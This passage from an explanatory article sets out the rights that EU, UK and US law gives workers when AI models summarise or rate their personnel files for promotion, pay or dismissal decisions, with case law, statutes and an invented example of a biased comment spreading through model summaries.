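If the finding favours the worker, the reviewer should also check manager A's ratings for years 2 and 3 against the measured results. The year 1 rating influenced later ratings, so correcting it alone could leave more than half of its effect in place. If nobody can re-rate years 2 and 3 fairly, the panel can rely on manager B's ratings and the measured results.

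Pay may need correction too. If the worker earned $50,000 and got a 1% raise instead of 3% because of the wrong rating, the loss is at least $1,000 a year, or about $5,000 by the end of year 6.

The employer then has to find the copies. A search for "team player" would miss the summary, which says "collaboration", so the employer needs a record of which entries went into each summary. The employer deletes every summary that used the comment and has the model write replacements from the corrected entries in a new conversation. The employer should keep the worker's complaint and the reviewer's finding out of the model's input, because a note about "a disputed comment on teamwork" would reintroduce the subject. If a new summary still lists collaboration as a concern, an old copy is probably still in the file.

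## What the law gives workers

Few laws require an employer to handle a complaint as thoroughly as the employer in the invented example did. A worker's rights depend mainly on where they work and how much the model contributed to the decision. Workers in the European Union have the broadest rights on paper. Most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers the personal information an employer holds. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain uses of AI, but most of the relevant ones don't apply yet. The United States has no general federal law on data protection or AI, so American workers rely on state laws and older laws against discrimination.

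### Being told that a model was used

The GDPR requires employers to tell workers how their personal data is used, but employers have to disclose automated decision-making only when a decision is solely automated. If managers read a model's summaries before deciding, the employer can therefore tell workers little about the model.

The AI Act classes AI systems meant for evaluating workers' performance, or for decisions on promotion or dismissal, as "high-risk", and employers will have to inform workers before using one. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) states that the Act requires only this notice and human oversight from employers, but Article 26 also requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months and, where they control the input, to make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose. A worker could use the relevance requirement to argue against including a six-year-old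 comment.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

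The same regulation exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a review tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years. That will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model, which vendors do often, counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

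Some American workers already have a right to notice when employers use automated tools to judge them. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge. New York City requires ten business days' notice before an employer uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, but its rule does not cover dismissal. California's privacy rules will require notice from 1 January 2027, but only from businesses that are large or trade heavily in personal data, and only for tools that largely replace human judgment.

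### Seeing the file

The most useful right a European worker has is to see their file, because it doesn't depend on how the employer made the decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a worker can ask for a copy of their personal data, and the employer normally has a month to supply it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's written comments are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the right covers manager A's "not a team player" and the model's summary. In *FT v DW* (2023), which involved a patient who wanted his records to sue his dentist, the court held that people don't have to give a reason for their request, so a worker can use the right to prepare a challenge.

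The right has limits. An employer can withhold details that would harm other people's rights, such as the name of a colleague who gave confidential feedback. The employer may also be able to withhold an instruction to list "three strengths and two concerns" if it is the same for every employee's file, because then it isn't information about the worker. Workers can't obtain a summary that a manager generated in a private chatbot and then deleted.

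The United Kingdom kept this right after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that an employer only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. British employers can also withhold management plans, such as a list of intended promotions, if disclosing them would harm the business.

No general federal law gives American private-sector workers the right to see their personnel files, but some states, including California and Illinois, do. California employers have 30 days to let a current or former employee inspect records about their performance.

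### Getting an explanation

The leading ruling on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know how the company had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

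The court in effect suggested a counterfactual test on one person's file. For the invented worker, an adequate explanation might be that the model proposed a 3, and that without manager A's three ratings it would have proposed a 4. An employer can produce this explanation without understanding how the model works internally. It can't honestly produce one by asking the model to explain the rating, because the model's answer may not describe what affected the rating.

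The employer has to give this explanation only if the decision was solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a manager made the decision, provided that the employer based it on a high-risk system's output and it seriously affects them. The employer must explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision.

The start date of this right is less clear. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it still officially applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are inside that chapter, and the exemption for older systems applies to the whole Act. So workers probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and even then only for new or redesigned systems.

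### Human review and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal has such effects, and refusal of a promotion probably does. Exceptions allow some automated decisions, for example when the person has consented, but the person can usually still ask for human review, give their side and contest the result.

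If a manager reads the model's summary and then decides, the decision is not solely automated, at least formally, so the worker has no right to human review under Article 22 or to the explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This is the main gap in European law for workers whose files a model has processed. The law relies on the manager as the safeguard, although experiments show that people often adopt a model's bias while believing they decided for themselves.

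The Court of Justice read "automated decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, nobody would have to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

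Suppose the panel refuses to promote the invented worker after reading the phrase "has struggled with collaboration". Under *SCHUFA*, the worker would have to show that the panel drew strongly on the summary. This is difficult when the summary is a page of prose with no recommendation, especially if the panel also held an interview. Reliance on a proposed rating is easier to test. If the model recommended against 50 candidates, the case would resemble *SCHUFA* if the panel promoted one of them, but not if it promoted 20. To find out how many were promoted, the worker would need the employer's records or a union that has collected many cases.

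*SCHUFA* also concerned two separate organisations, so it fits best when an outside vendor scores the worker and the employer acts on the score. If the employer runs the model itself, a court would more naturally ask whether the manager had a real part in the decision.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that a team of specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the specialists' involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain its automated decisions, including how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles.

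These rulings would help the invented worker if someone approved 200 proposed ratings in five hours, or 90 seconds each. They would help much less against a panel that read the file, interviewed the worker and argued for half an hour, even if every member started with manager A's opinion in mind. The rulings bind only Dutch courts, though courts elsewhere can follow the reasoning.

The AI Act uses a different test. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard both read the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) this way. The final version is due by the end of 2026.

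Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for tools that don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A vendor might argue that a summary only helps the manager prepare to make one. But the exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A tool that summarises a worker's strengths and weaknesses is probably profiling under that definition.

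| What the model does | Solely automated under the GDPR? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies a manager's draft | No | Probably not, because it improves work a person has finished |
| Summarises the worker's history | Rarely | Probably |
| Proposes a rating | Possibly, if managers nearly always accept it | Yes |
| Ranks workers for promotion or dismissal | Yes, unless someone genuinely reviews the ranking | Yes |

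The right-hand column covers tools meant for personnel decisions. The case is harder when a manager pastes an employee's file into a general chatbot, which has no such purpose. Under the Act, anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the duties of its provider, which are much heavier than an employer's, and few managers are likely to know this.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions about people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo, so it avoids the problem with the word "solely". Platforms must give written reasons when they suspend someone's account, and only a person may decide to suspend or terminate it. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The invented worker is an ordinary employee and would have much stronger rights as a courier for one of these apps.

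Most couriers don't have these rights yet either. All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and Lithuania appears to be the fourth. About half of the other countries were debating bills. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

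Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Employers may now let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, as long as they tell the worker, let the worker respond and provide human review on request. The stricter old rules still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and they will cover some employers because personnel files often record sick leave. The Act defines a "solely automated" decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to the Amsterdam court's approach. The rules on automated decisions therefore still do not cover a model's summary that a manager properly considers.

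California's privacy rules use a similar but more explicit test. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A new manager who has only the summary might fail the second requirement. If nobody passes the test, the worker can opt out of the automated decision, unless the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

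### Correcting the record

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, regardless of how the employer made its decision. But an opinion can be unfair even if it accurately records what someone thought. In *Nowak*, the court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if, for example, they failed to record what the examiner really thought. On that reading, Manager A's comment that the worker was not a team player is accurate, because Manager A really did think so.

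The worker has better arguments about the context and the summary. The comment is incomplete without the emails about testing, and Article 16 allows a worker to add a statement. The worker can call "has struggled with collaboration" inaccurate, because the file doesn't support it as a fact. The model's rewording made the judgment more damaging but also easier to challenge in law. The employer's general duty to keep data accurate should then extend to other copies of the sentence.

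In Illinois, if the employer and the employee can't agree to change a record, the employee can write a statement, which the employer must attach to the disputed part. This works well for a human reader who sees both the record and the statement, but a model given both may repeat the criticism and omit the reply, so the worker's side may not reach the next manager. Californians can ask a larger business to correct inaccurate data, and the business weighs the evidence on each side.

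The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, may help when an outside company compiles a report on a worker. It covers reports used for promotion and retention as well as hiring. The employer must give the worker a copy before acting against them, and the worker can dispute errors with the company that wrote the report. It is doubtful that the Act covers software that analyses an employer's own files, because it was written for agencies that gather information about people from elsewhere.

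### Freedom from discrimination

Laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. In the EU, Britain and the United States, they cover promotion, pay and dismissal as well as hiring. But they protect people only against unequal treatment linked to characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. Manager A's dislike of the invented worker came from a dispute about a project, so these laws wouldn't apply. In most American states, an employer may dismiss someone because of a review that is wrong.

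Courts have sometimes held employers responsible when an unbiased manager relied on an earlier, discriminatory judgment. Supervisors who resented the Army Reserve service of Vincent Staub, an American hospital technician, put a warning in his file. A personnel executive who did not share their hostility read the file and fired him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, acting out of such bias, intends to cause a dismissal and helps to cause it. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager created a false record of poor performance against a whistleblower, and a colleague relied on it in good faith to dismiss her. The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was the whistleblowing.

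The same logic should apply if a model summarised the file between a manager's biased comment and the worker's dismissal, although each added step makes proof harder. Under *Staub*, the worker would have to show that the manager who wrote the comment, perhaps six years earlier, intended the dismissal.

Time limits can also defeat a claim based on an old rating. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre factory, said discriminatory evaluations had held down her pay for years. She ended up earning $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late. Congress changed the law in 2009, so each affected pay cheque now restarts the time limit. The change covers pay claims, but a worker who is refused promotion still has to complain within months.

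Workers can prove discrimination more easily in the EU, where the employer must disprove it once the worker has shown facts that suggest it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system was fair. An employer that can't explain why its model rates women lower could likewise have to prove that the model is fair.

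American law also allows disparate impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice that harms one group more than another. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software helped get him rejected for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated. The case is about hiring, but workers could make the same argument against a vendor whose tool rates employees for promotion.

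California and Illinois explicitly apply their discrimination laws to software. California's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" one, so a model that writes a summary for a manager can qualify. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and workers can request it in a lawsuit. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in promotion, discipline, discharge and certain other decisions.

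New York City requires a yearly bias audit, which compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race or how highly it scores them. The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, so it probably doesn't cover a prose summary. A model can also pass an audit of group averages while treating individuals arbitrarily, as the experiment with renamed résumés showed.

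### Which laws cover promotion and dismissal

| Law | Promotion | Dismissal | Starts | Covers a summary that a manager properly considers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | May 2018 | Usually not |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Probably |
| Platform Work Directive (app workers only) | Yes | Yes | Due 2 December 2026 | Yes, if it supports the decision |
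| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | 5 February 2026 | No |
| California discrimination rules | Yes | Yes | 1 October 2025 | Yes |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois AI amendment | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2026 | Probably |
| New York City audit law | Yes | No | July 2023 | Probably not |

### Proposals and retreats

The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the app workers' rights to ordinary employees. The European Parliament asked for such a law in December 2025. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the Act's aims. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) says publication is expected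 on 15 December 2026 and reports that trade unions already want the text reworked.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that the new law should give workers a right to independent human review and a right to know which data and criteria shape important decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. They say privacy law alone isn't enough because a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness.

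Even a strong proposal would take years to help workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for putting it into national law, which most countries have now missed. A new directive on the same timetable would reach workers at the end of 2031.

In the United States, the most ambitious state proposals have been vetoed or delayed. In 2025, California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because he considered its notice requirements too broad. Its sponsor introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that included notice, correction and appeal for people affected by important decisions, including those about jobs. In 2025 the legislature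 postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to rewrite it continued, so workers there may need to check which version applies.

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on these laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply with state AI laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.
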